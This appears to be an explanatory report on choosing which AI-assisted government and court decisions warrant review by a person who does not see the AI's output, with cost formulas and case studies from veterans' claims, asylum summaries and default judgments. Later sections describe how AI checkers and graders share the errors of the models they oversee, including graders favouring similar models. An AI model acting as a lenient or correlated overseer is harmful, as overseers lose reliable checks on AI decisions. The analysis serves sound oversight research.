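# Deciding which oversight decisions warrant unassisted human review

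## What is unassisted review, and what makes it costly?

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person checks what the system does and can stop it or change the result. Laws and company rules on artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on this oversight. Increasingly, the reviewer uses an AI language model to summarize the file, find the rule that applies, or propose an answer. This saves time and often improves the result, but when the model is wrong, the reviewer may make the same mistake.

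In unassisted review, a person judges a case from the underlying evidence, without an AI's conclusion, reasoning, summary or selection of that evidence. This is slow, so an organization with thousands of cases can rarely review them all this way, and someone has to choose which ones to include.

### One claim under five arrangements

A veteran in the United States who already receives monthly compensation for high blood pressure might ask for more because the condition has worsened. An official at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) then has to determine which blood pressure readings predominate in the medical record, and whether the record is good enough to decide the claim without a new examination. *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), a report by the department's inspector general (VA OIG), describes a tool that does part of this work. It pulls readings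 and medication data from VA treatment records and compiles them into a summary sheet. A hypothetical, more capable system could also write up the claim and propose a disability rating, which sets the payment. The VA could use such a system in five ways.

The VA could let the AI decide alone. The system would set the rating, a letter would go out, and no official would look at the claim unless the veteran complained. The VA already automates some decisions on death benefits for veterans' survivors, and errors can go unnoticed. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found at least 8,000 decisions or letters for the year to August 2024 that left out findings in the survivor's favor.

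In assisted review, the official opens the claim, sees the AI's proposed rating, its reasons and its summary of the record, and accepts or changes the rating. In review with AI-gathered evidence only, the AI picks out the pages that bear on the claim, and the official reads those pages in the original and works out a rating without seeing a proposal or write-up.

In unassisted review, the official works from the full record and never sees the AI's output. In human-first review, the official also starts from the full record, but writes down a rating before seeing the AI's and may then revise it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this pre-commitment and notes that it leaves a trail for later analysis. Human-first review takes at least as much of the official's time as unassisted review, because the official does the whole job and then reads the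 AI's version.

| Arrangement | AI output in view when the official first forms a judgment | AI output in view at the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | No official judges the claim | No official judges the claim |
| Assisted review | Rating, reasons, summary, chosen pages | Rating, reasons, summary, chosen pages |
| AI-gathered evidence only | Chosen pages | Chosen pages |
| Human-first review | None | Rating, reasons, summary, chosen pages |
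| Unassisted review | None | None |

### What has to stay out of sight

The AI's conclusion is the obvious thing to withhold, but other information can reveal it. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in technology that uses AI to analyze food-assistance cases and flag possible problems. A caseworker who receives a flagged case and nothing else still learns roughly what the AI concluded. To get an unassisted opinion, an office would have to hide the flag, for instance by mixing flagged and unflagged cases in one pile. A confidence score also reveals the conclusion, and the AI's reasoning usually does too, even with its last line removed.

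The choice of evidence is easier to overlook because everything on the official's screen is genuine. According to the inspector general's findings, as reproduced by OrangeSlices AI, the VA's blood pressure sheets lacked comprehensive readings, and officials still had to search the records manually. In 16 of the 60 claims they tested (27%), the inspectors found inaccurate and inconsistent determinations about the predominant readings or about whether the claim needed an examination. That figure alone doesn't show that the sheets caused the mistakes, since officials may also misread records they have searched themselves. But it does show how much can depend on which readings the sheets include. Software reviewers face the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) observes that a reviewer may look over a compact list of an AI coding agent's changes without knowing whether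 it includes the riskiest decisions.

Researchers can separate these layers in practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking assistant that let them independently show or hide its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The layers affected people differently, a result covered with the experiments on AI influence.

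Ordinary software need not count as an assisting AI, which here means any AI system that helps the reviewer. An official who searches the record for "hypertension" and gets every page containing that word still chooses which evidence to consider. But if a model ranks the pages by relevance and the official reads only the top ten, the ranking determines what evidence the official sees. Many search tools fall between these cases, and a sensible test is whether the official had a real chance of finding the pages the tool left out or ranked low.

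### Reading a file that an AI wrote

The summary is the hardest layer to classify, as Britain's asylum system shows. The Home office, the interior ministry, decides asylum claims largely based on long interviews. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group, reports that since April 2026 all the ministry's asylum caseworkers have had a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o to summarize the transcripts. Open Rights Group is a campaign group that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. The tool does not propose a decision, but an official who refuses a claim after reading only the summary has not done an unassisted review, because the model selected the facts the official weighed.

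The summaries are sometimes inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) records that specialists read every summary before a 2024 pilot and withdrew 9% for these faults. Live use has no such filter. Open Rights Group found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated from April to July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that of 203 summaries the ministry did check, 45 (22%) failed. The pilot found no effect on the quality of decisions, but it could reveal little about what officials do with a faulty summary, because specialists had already removed the ones they knew to be faulty.

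The government's answer is that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, as the minister Alex Norris stated in a written reply to Parliament, *Asylum* (2026). An official who follows that rule is partly unassisted, because they reach their own verdict and can check the summary against the transcript. But they read the transcript with the AI's outline of the story already in mind. An omission is also much harder to catch than a wrong date, which stands out against the transcript. The official can find an omission only by reading the whole transcript, and the pilot's summaries gave no references to help.

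It is unclear how closely officials follow the rule. According to the Home Office, officials in the pilot who had summaries spent 23 minutes less on the transcripts, a saving of 32%. Some of that time may have been saved because they already knew the outline and could read faster, and some because they skipped pages.

Reading the original file does not always make a review unassisted, because the file can include AI text. U.S. Medicine's *AI helps VA decrease claims backlogs GAO warns of unintended consequences* reports that the VA uses AI to fill out memos on veterans' exposure to toxic substances. An official who reads the entire record of such a claim will also read the AI's work. A fully unassisted review would have to rely on the service records instead of the memo.

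### Having the final say is something else

Agencies usually defend their use of AI by pointing out that a person decides. A senior VA technology official assured Congress that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee", as U.S. Medicine reports, and Norris made a similar point about asylum. Both statements may be true, but they concern who has the authority to decide, not whether that person reached the decision without the AI. An official in assisted review still has full authority. Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer present does not make the oversight reliable. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), VA employees say that an automated claims tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits, even though people sign off on disability claims.

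A person can also do unassisted review without having any power over the outcome. One example is an auditor who re-examines old claims from the original records but cannot change any of them.

### What it costs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recalls a trade-off from older research on automation, between overseers who defer to the machine and overseers who end up doing everything themselves. Unassisted review accepts the second problem. Its cost has four parts, which fall on different people.

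Expert time is the easiest burden of unassisted review to measure. When a person sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the paperwork meets the law. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports that the Superior Court of Los Angeles handles up to 30,000 such requests a year and that its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, or up to 2,000 hours a year. Research assistants who checked the same kind of file with written guidelines took 14.1 minutes, and at that pace that many requests would take about 7,000 hours. The attorneys' shorter review is also unassisted, but it is not thorough. In one random sample, the court granted all 92 requests, although six had defects that should have blocked them. An agency that budgets for unassisted review at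 the speed of its current manual checks may get very little scrutiny from it.

Unassisted review also causes delay, which usually affects people outside the reviewing office. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* shows that, in figures for 2025, 64,426 British asylum claims awaited a first decision and 33,595 of them had waited more than six months. In the Home Office's pilots, the estimated saving was 23 minutes a case from the summaries and 37 from a companion tool that searches country information. Giving up both would therefore add about an hour to each claim, or some 64,000 hours across the queue. That is around a year's work for 40 officials. A ministry could presumably pay for them, but claimants would have to wait while it hired and trained them.

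Third, reviewers are less accurate without good help. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that a review detects, and a false reversal is a sound decision that a review wrongly overturns. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review default judgment requests, some with an AI's recommendations and supporting quotations and some without. The unassisted students caught 73% of the defects serious enough to block a judgment, and the assisted students caught 82%. There were only 11 such defects, so the gap is a single case. The evidence on false reversals is stronger because it covers nearly 200 cases. Unassisted students wrongly rejected 18% of the requests that had no such defect, and assisted students 9%. The assisted students were also about a quarter faster. The unassisted students had a checklist and up to ten minutes a case, more than the court's own staff get, so a real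 office might lose more by doing without the AI.

The loss can be larger where the AI is much better than the reviewer. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, the AI correctly judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for paid online raters working alone.

Finally, people have to stay in practice. An official who always has the AI's summary may lose the ability to read a 50-page transcript without one, and an agency that wants to keep that skill available must put resources into maintaining it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Practice does seem to help: the unassisted raters in the experiments by Jain and colleagues reached 82.7% in a later round, when the same pool had more experience. But when people practice on live cases, their work is slower and less accurate while they are still learning.

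### What it might buy

Despite these costs, unassisted review has one benefit that the other arrangements may not, which is that the reviewer doesn't inherit the AI's errors. If the AI overlooks a run of high readings in the veteran's record, an official who works from the AI's pages will probably overlook them too. An official who reads the record alone may make other mistakes, but has no particular reason to make that one. Human-first review might offer the same benefit if the agency keeps and uses the official's first judgment, because the official forms it before seeing the AI's work.

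This hypothesis could be wrong. The same cases may be hard for people and models, a forged document can fool both, and an official who has worked with an AI for years may have picked up its habits. Assisted reviewers may also keep most of their independence, in which case unassisted review would add little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and machine*, find that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions.

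The fact-checking experiments offer early, mixed evidence on whether unassisted people make the same mistakes as the AI. Jain and colleagues looked at the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI's accuracy fell to 60.5% on these, while the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time, so the raters did not make all the AI's mistakes. But the raters had been right on 80.6% of the full set, so they also found these sentences harder, though the AI did worse on them. A proper test would use cases with known answers and count how often the person and the AI are both wrong on the same case.

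If unassisted review has a real benefit, four features of a decision might make that benefit worth more. The first is irreversibility, because nobody can later repair the harm from an error that the review missed. The second is that the reviewer and the assisting AI tend to fail on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. The third is that the decision is about an AI system, such as whether to release one, because the assisting AI may then be helping to judge itself or a closely related model. The fourth is low verifiability, where no reliable check exists apart from the AI that made the decision. A person's own judgment may then be the only other opinion available, though it may also be a poor one.

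## When is an unassisted review worth more than it costs?

Suppose an agency gives every claim an assisted review and is considering switching some claims to unassisted review. For a single decision, the agency can use a short formula to weigh the errors the switch might catch against the extra time and false reversals.

### The break-even formula

Let e be the probability that the decision is wrong before the review. The catch rate is qₐ for assisted reviewers and qᵤ for unassisted ones, and their false reversal rates are fₐ and fᵤ. A wrong decision that the reviewer misses causes a loss of L, and a false reversal causes a loss of l. The unassisted review costs c more than the assisted one, counting staff time and delay.

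Assisted review leaves an expected loss of e(1 − qₐ)L from missed errors, because the decision has to be wrong and the reviewer has to miss it. False reversals add (1 − e)fₐl. Putting qᵤ and fᵤ in place of qₐ and fₐ gives the expected loss under unassisted review. Subtract that from the loss under assisted review, take away the extra cost, and the remainder is the gain from switching:

gain = e(qᵤ − qₐ)L − (1 − e)(fᵤ − fₐ)l − c

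The value of a review is the expected loss it prevents, minus its cost and the harm it does by reversing correct decisions. The gain from an unassisted review is its value minus the value of an assisted one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of decisions are wrong. Unassisted reviewers catch 60% of the wrong decisions and overturn 4% of the sound ones, while assisted reviewers catch 40% and overturn 1%. An unassisted review costs $200 more than an assisted one, and each false reversal costs $1,000. Among 1,000 decisions, 20 are wrong, and unassisted reviewers catch 12 of them instead of 8. For those four extra catches, the agency pays $200,000 more for reviews and $29,400 for about 29 more false reversals. The switch to unassisted review breaks even when L, the value of each extra catch, is $57,350.

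Now suppose the assisting AI tends to make the same error as the original decision, and reviewers who see its answer usually accept it, so the assisted catch rate falls to 10%, or 2 of the 20 errors. Unassisted reviewers now catch ten more errors than assisted ones, and the break-even falls to $22,940. Experiments, covered next, can show how often reviewers actually repeat an AI's errors.

Whether unassisted reviewers catch more errors than assisted ones (the sign of qᵤ − qₐ) matters more than any of the amounts. If unassisted reviewers instead catch 40% of errors and assisted reviewers catch 60%, each decision switched to unassisted review loses $459 when L is $57,350 and $4,229 when L is $1 million. Higher stakes increase the loss when unassisted reviewers catch fewer errors, so high stakes alone don't justify unassisted review, though they are a common reason for insisting on it.

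In the default judgment experiment by Worledge and colleagues, unassisted law students caught a smaller share of defects, made false reversals more often and worked more slowly. Taken at face value, those results rule out switching to unassisted review, however much harm a missed defect does. But the nine-point gap in catch rates came from a single defect, so the true gap could run the other way. If it does, a missed defect would still have to do about 14 times as much harm as a false reversal for the switch to be worthwhile, even ignoring the extra time. That ratio comes from the court's sample, in which 86 requests were sound and six were defective. It is not absurd, since a creditor can presumably file again, while the person sued may end up paying a debt that the creditor never properly proved.

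Most decisions are sound, so reviewers get many more chances to make a false reversal than to catch an error. In the invented example, they see 49 sound decisions for every wrong one. If a false reversal cost $10,000 instead of $1,000, the break-even would more than double, to $123,500.

Other authors have derived similar formulas, mostly to compare human review with no review. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, considers software that reads amounts and account numbers from invoices and bank statements. By Lonkar's rule, a person should check a field when the chance that it is wrong exceeds the error rate that remains after review plus the ratio of review cost to loss. As the loss grows, that ratio approaches zero, but the error rate after review stays the same. So here too, high stakes cannot justify a reviewer who leaves more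 errors than the software made. The rule has no separate term for false reversals, though Lonkar recommends measuring how often reviewers change correct output. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) does assign separate costs to a reviewer's misses and false alarms.

An agency that knows its losses better than its costs can solve for c instead. In the first example, with L at $100,000, each unassisted review is worth up to $371 extra. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) similarly derives the highest review cost at which sending ambiguous cases to people still lowers the expected total cost.

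The calculation can also use minutes as its unit. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) asks when an AI tool that saves time but lets more errors through is worth using. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. Lijo doesn't assume how serious a defect is, but reports the threshold at which the decision changes, so that readers who know their own stakes can decide. Reporting a break-even L lets readers do the same.

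### A review that could not change the decision

The formula is a special case of an older idea, the value of information. To find what a piece of information is worth before getting it, you list what it might reveal, work out what you would do in each case, and compare each result with that of what you would have done anyway. You then average the improvements, weighted by their probabilities. If you would act the same way whatever you learned, the information is worth nothing for that decision. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces three measures of this value. Schlaifer (1959) used the expected gain in money, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) the expected gain in utility, and Howard (1967) the most the decision-maker should pay.

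For oversight, this means a review must be able to change the outcome. A reviewer who never overturns anything has a catch rate and a false reversal rate of zero, so the review only adds cost. The same is true of an auditor who cannot reopen old claims, though the audit can still help with a different decision, such as whether to keep using the system, because it helps the agency estimate e.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of consulting a person who checks an AI equals the expected regret of keeping the AI's choice after hearing what the person thinks. If no opinion the person might give would make another choice better, consulting them has no value, even when their opinion would greatly improve the AI's estimate of the facts.

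They then tested how often this happens with chest X-rays. An image model estimated the probabilities of five conditions on 500 X-rays, and five radiologists also read them. For each radiologist, the majority view of the other four was treated as the correct answer. When a missed condition and a false alarm are equally bad, the best policy is to treat any patient whose probability of disease is above one half. Many of the model's estimates were close to one half, so a radiologist's opinion often changed the decision. The opinion tended to be more valuable for the decision in cases where it improved the prediction more, with an average rank correlation of 0.48.

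Using the same X-rays and readings, Shah and colleagues next weighted a false alarm five times as heavily as a miss, which raises the decision threshold to a probability of five sixths. Few of the model's estimates came near it. For 18 of the 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value on any X-ray. Even among the tenth of cases where the model and the radiologist disagreed most, the opinion had no estimated value in 97.4%, compared with 11.2% when both errors were weighted equally.

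A theoretical value of this kind is an upper limit because it assumes that people make the best use of what they know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that people may misread an AI's recommendation or give it the wrong weight. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that, in one task with videos of faces, the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total possible information value, people's unaided decisions about 15%, and their decisions with the AI's predictions in view only 30%. The AI's help doubled the value of people's decisions, but they still did worse than if they had copied the AI.

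The case for unassisted review depends on this gap. A reviewer who used information perfectly could never do worse after seeing an AI's answer, because they could read the file just as carefully and ignore the answer if it was useless. Unassisted review can catch more errors than assisted review only if real reviewers rely too much on the AI or read less of the file once they have its answer. The catch rates in the formula therefore have to be the ones reviewers actually achieve.

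### Where human judgment adds something

The X-ray results are evidence against sending a case to a person when the AI and a human reviewer would probably disagree, as many offices do. A study of peer review gives another reason not to. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) asked in *When Should Humans Step In?* which parts of a complicated judgment a person should make when an AI has already made a low-cost attempt at all of them.

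One method splits the judgment into factors, which for a scientific paper might be clarity, originality and the strength of the evidence. The AI scores every factor, people score only a few, and a statistical model combines the scores to predict the final outcome, in this case the average overall score from the paper's reviewers. The goal is to choose the factors for people to score that minimize the prediction's squared error.

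Under squared error, the error of the best prediction is the variation in outcomes that the available scores cannot explain. The total variation is fixed, and the AI's scores explain the same amount of it whichever factors people score. The error is therefore smallest when the human scores explain as much of the remaining variation as possible.

To isolate that part, Tan and colleagues predict each human score from the AI's scores, using past papers that have both, and keep the remainder. Assuming that the outcome depends on the scores in a linear way, and that people score the same factors for every paper, the value of asking about a single factor is

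value = β² × (variance of the remainder)

where β measures how strongly the remainder predicts the outcome. Human effort belongs where people's judgments vary in ways that the AI cannot predict and where that variation matters for the result.

An unassisted review can add more where the average gap between the AI's scores and people's is smaller. Imagine that an AI scores the clarity of three papers 8, 7 and 5, while people score them 6, 5 and 3. The AI is two points too generous every time, so anyone who knows this can subtract two without asking a person. For strength of evidence, the AI gives all three papers a 6, while people give them 8, 6 and 4. The average gap is smaller, about 1.3 points, but nobody can tell from the AI's scores which papers have stronger evidence. If clarity and evidence both matter to the outcome, a person should review the evidence.

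Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided the judgment into ten aspects and used three inexpensive language models. They mainly measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the reviewers' average score on a scale of 1 to 10.

When asked only for an overall score, GPT-5-mini was off by about 1.87 points. It also recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. A statistical model fitted to its ten aspect scores reduced the error to about 0.70, and using human scores on all ten aspects reduced it to 0.481. Combining human scores on three well-chosen aspects with the AI's scores gave an error of 0.475, about the same as using human scores on all ten. With the other two language models, the three-aspect error was within 0.013 points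 of the error from using all ten human scores.

Plausible alternatives to the rule did worse. When choosing two aspects, picking those where the AI and the reviewers would probably disagree most gave an error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the rule did. Picking the aspects whose remainders best predicted the outcome, ignoring how much those remainders varied, was often worse than choosing at random.

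The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, how original the work is, and how significant it is. A fixed list of those three did equally well. The study supports asking people about the right things, but it does not show that an office gains by choosing different questions for each case.

The work was also entirely retrospective, so no reviewer actually answered three questions instead of ten. A language model extracted the human aspect scores from published reviews that came with the overall scores the researchers were trying to predict, which inflates the result. To check for this, they used one reviewer's aspect scores to predict the average score of the others. Three aspects then closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using the AI's scores alone and adding the human scores on all ten aspects, compared with 94% to 98% before. The saving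 in effort is also uncertain, because a reviewer has to read most of the paper whether they answer three questions or ten. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved.

A larger limitation is that the method treats human judgment as the truth. If reviewers and the AI share a prejudice against unconventional ideas, the AI predicts the reviewers' scores well, the remainder is small, and the rule calls for no unassisted review. Skipping the review may be right in one respect, because a person with the same prejudice, who has a low qᵤ in the formula, would not catch the error. But the agency still needs some other check to find it.

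The rule is also designed to make a score accurate, while the formula at the start of this section is about a choice. Information that moves a paper's predicted score from 7.0 to a more accurate 7.6 reduces squared error, even if the conference would accept the paper at either score. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they predicted acceptance or rejection, so this difference may not have mattered much for their data. It could matter a lot where most cases are far from the decision threshold, as with the X-rays when false alarms counted heavily.

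### Error rates that nobody knows

The formula needs an error rate and two catch rates, and few organizations know any of them. The break-even is very sensitive to the error rate. The table varies that rate and keeps the other numbers from the invented example.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Break-even L if assisted reviewers catch 40% | Break-even L if assisted reviewers catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
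| 0.2% | $574,850 | $229,940 |
| 2% | $57,350 | $22,940 |
| 10% | $11,350 | $4,540 |

If an agency thinks its error rate is between 0.2% and 10%, its highest break-even value for L is about 50 times its lowest. The agency may still be able to decide if L is clearly above or below all the break-even values in that range.

Unassisted reviewers overturn some sound decisions, so the share they overturn is not the error rate. In the invented example, they overturn about 51 decisions in 1,000, of which 39 were sound. An agency that counted every reversal as an error would put its error rate at 5.1% instead of 2% and overestimate the value of another unassisted review. To avoid this, the agency needs a way to determine which reversals were right, such as a panel with more time and better evidence.

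Comparing catch rates takes even more work. Telling a 60% catch rate from a 40% one takes nearly 100 wrong decisions under each kind of review, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If 2% of decisions are wrong, that means around 5,000 cases for each. An agency can plant known errors to reduce the number of cases, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

An error-free record also has to be long to be good evidence that errors are rare. Lonkar calculates that an office would need to check about 2,995 items without finding an error to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the items are independent, which a hundred invoices made from one supplier's template would not be.

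Underestimating the AI's error rate can also waste more time than overestimating it. In a simple model of checking, Lijo assumes that a worker needs five minutes on average to find a defect when there is one, that a missed defect leads to ten hours of lost time, and that a repair takes ten minutes. A worker who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed defects are counted. A worker who thinks it errs ten times more often than it does loses about 7 minutes. These figures hold when the AI's true error rate is high enough for both workers to do some checking.

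Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures each. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the AI checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. People may respond less sharply, but the result suggests that an office unsure of its error rate should lean towards the higher estimates.

Some conclusions hold despite considerable uncertainty. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food-assistance payments that combine AI flags with ordinary checks. When the assumed chance that a reviewer corrects a flagged error rises from 60% to 100%, the number of jurisdictions that reach the target rises only from 24 to 27. If reviewers work from the AI's flags alone, the number rises from 17 to 21.

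### What a single loss figure leaves out

The formula uses one value of L for every wrong decision. This assumes that the errors reviewers catch are as serious as the ones they miss, but they may be less serious or more serious. For example, unassisted asylum officials might mostly catch wrong dates, which seldom decide a case, or they might mostly catch missing accounts of torture. L should be the average loss from the errors that one kind of review would catch and the other would not.

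An error by an AI system may also recur. Tan and colleagues note that an AI's errors are correlated across cases, while a person's slips tend to be idiosyncratic. When a reviewer finds that the VA's automated letters leave out favorable findings, the agency can correct thousands of other letters as well as the one under review. A formula for a single decision omits that benefit unless L includes it, and including it can make a review worthwhile that otherwise would not be.

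The formula is of little use for weighing costs when the possible loss is very large. Suppose a wrong decision would cost $1 billion and the other costs are the same as before, about $229 a decision. Unassisted review then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of disaster by one in 4.4 million. Almost any argument that review helps, including a bad one, will imply an effect at least that large. No test could confirm an effect that small, since even showing that disasters are rarer than one in 4.4 million would take about 13 million cases without one. If review makes disaster more likely by the same amount, the agency loses as much as it hoped to gain. For these decisions, the agency has to judge from experiments and mechanisms whether an unassisted person would catch more or less than an assisted one.

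Averages may also be the wrong measure when a loss could destroy the organization. The formula treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion the same as a certain loss of $1,000, but most people would pay more than $1,000 to avoid the first. An agency could replace money with utility, a scale that gives ruinous losses extra weight. However, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the expected gain in utility to compare one decision with another when attitudes to risk matter.

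To limit the damage, Lonkar proposes that an organization set a maximum rate for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a missing minus sign, and let software run on its own only if the upper confidence limit for every one of these error rates is below its maximum. A system that gets too many minus signs wrong then fails, even if its average accuracy is excellent and its other errors do little harm. Someone still has to choose the maximum rates.

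Many harms have no price. An official who wrongly refuses asylum may send a person back to prison or death, and any dollar figure for that will look arbitrary. Measuring the harm in false reversals helps somewhat. In the invented example, the break-even is a little over 57 false reversals, so the agency can ask whether letting one wrong decision stand is worse than overturning 57 sound ones. That is still a moral judgment, but people can argue about it without first agreeing on the price of a life.

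People may well disagree about L, partly because different people bear the costs. The agency pays for the reviewer's time, while the applicant bears most of the loss from a wrong refusal. An agency that counts only its own budget will set L too low and conclude that unassisted review is rarely worthwhile. Shah and colleagues warn that if the assumed costs are wrong or contested, their method will assign too little review to some groups. They recommend checking which groups lose human review.

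A formula can overlook a value such as ethics. In the study of peer review, Tan and colleagues' rule never chose ethics as an aspect for people to judge. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed it, so the human scores hardly varied and there was almost nothing for the rule to detect. If a paper had a serious ethical problem, only the AI would have assessed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that the institution decide in advance which factors a person must always judge, and take those out of the calculation. For ethics, this added one question per paper and changed the prediction error by at most 0.0071 points.

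## Do reviewers who see an AI's answer repeat its errors?

Switching a decision to unassisted review helps only if the unassisted reviewer catches more errors, so the cases that matter are the ones an AI gets wrong. Assisted review often involves two AI systems, one that made the decision and another that helps a person check it. The person can miss an error if the assisting AI makes the same mistake and the person goes along with it.

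### Checks that fail on the same cases

Suppose an AI gets 10% of decisions wrong and a checker misses 40% of errors. Then 4% of all decisions will be wrong and go undetected (10% × 40%), but only if the checker spots this AI's errors as easily as any others. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee modeled what happens when this kind of assumption fails for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies their model to AI systems that write and check software.

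For a case x, let b(x) be the probability that the AI gets it wrong, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses the error if there is one. E stands for the average over all cases. Assume that for any given case the two failures are independent, like separate coin tosses. The share of decisions that are wrong and get past the checker is then

escape rate = E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

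The last term, the covariance, is positive if the checker tends to miss errors in the same cases that the AI tends to get wrong, zero if the two are unrelated, and negative if the checker tends to miss fewer errors in the cases that the AI is more likely to get wrong.

In the following invented example, half the cases are easy and half are hard.

| | Easy half | Hard half | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
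| AI gets the decision wrong | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Checker misses an error | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Decision is wrong and gets through | 0.2% | 12.6% | 6.4% |

The averages are the same as before, but the share of decisions that are wrong and get through rises from 4% to 6.4%. The extra 2.4 points are the covariance. Nine out of ten of the AI's errors fall in the hard half, where the checker is weak, so the checker catches only 36% of them overall. An agency that tested the checker on errors spread evenly over both halves would expect it to catch 60%.

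Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio divides the observed escape rate by the rate expected if the AI and the checker failed independently. Here it is 6.4 divided by 4, or 1.6. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and a ratio below 1 means the checker is unusually good at spotting this AI's errors.

To estimate the ratio, an agency can give the checker some errors that the AI made and others that somebody planted. The agency then divides the share of the AI's errors that the checker missed by the share of planted errors it missed, in this case 64% by 40%. Ghanem recommends a new estimate whenever either model changes, and a separate one for each kind of error, because a checker may be independent of the AI on one kind but not on another. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the ratio will be too high.

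An agency needs to know a checker's catch rate as well as its ratio, because a poor checker can have a low ratio. A checker that misses every error has a ratio of exactly 1. The miss rate also limits how high the ratio can go. A checker that misses 40% of planted errors can't score above 2.5, while one that misses 10% could score up to 10.

### From the assisting AI to the reviewer

So far the checker has worked alone. A reviewer who sees an AI's answer can copy it, and a small extension of the model shows when copying does harm.

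Consider only the decisions that are wrong. Let s be the share of them in which the assisting AI misses the error, and m the share that a person working alone would miss. Suppose that an assisted reviewer follows the assisting AI with probability a, and otherwise judges as they would have done alone. Then

share missed with assistance = a × s + (1 − a) × m

and unassisted review catches more errors by a × (s − m). Whether it does better at all depends on whether the assisting AI misses more of these errors than the person would. The reviewer's deference, a, makes the difference bigger or smaller but does not change its direction.

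The checker in the example misses 64% of the AI's errors when working alone, and so catches 36%. Suppose this person now gets help from a second AI and follows it 80% of the time. If the second AI has different weaknesses from the first and misses only 30% of its errors, the assisted checker catches 63% of them. If the second AI shares the first one's weaknesses and misses 85%, the assisted checker catches just 19%.

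Real reviewers don't follow an AI at a constant rate. They may be more likely to reject its answer when it is wrong, because wrong answers sometimes look odd, and this helps assisted review. They may also read less of the file once they have an answer, which makes assisted review worse. Still, the formula shows what to look for in the evidence: whether AI models miss one another's errors, and whether people accept those errors.

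### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of language models overlap. Two accurate models will usually agree simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that they would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

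A score of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a positive score means they agree more often. The measure accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This matters for oversight because a reviewer who sees two conflicting answers knows that at least one of them is wrong.

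The study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in the same band from other developers. On multiple-choice questions, the mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more. Harder questions produced only slightly more overlap, so difficulty explains little of the trend. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones could behave differently.

In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine models graded other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One grader, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, against 51% for Llama). The bias extended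 beyond a model's own output to similar models from other families. The researchers did not vary how similar the models were, so they can't be sure that similarity caused the higher marks.

Computer programs allow a stricter test, because a program either passes a test case or fails it. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defense program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They requested 69 programs, using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed an entry test.

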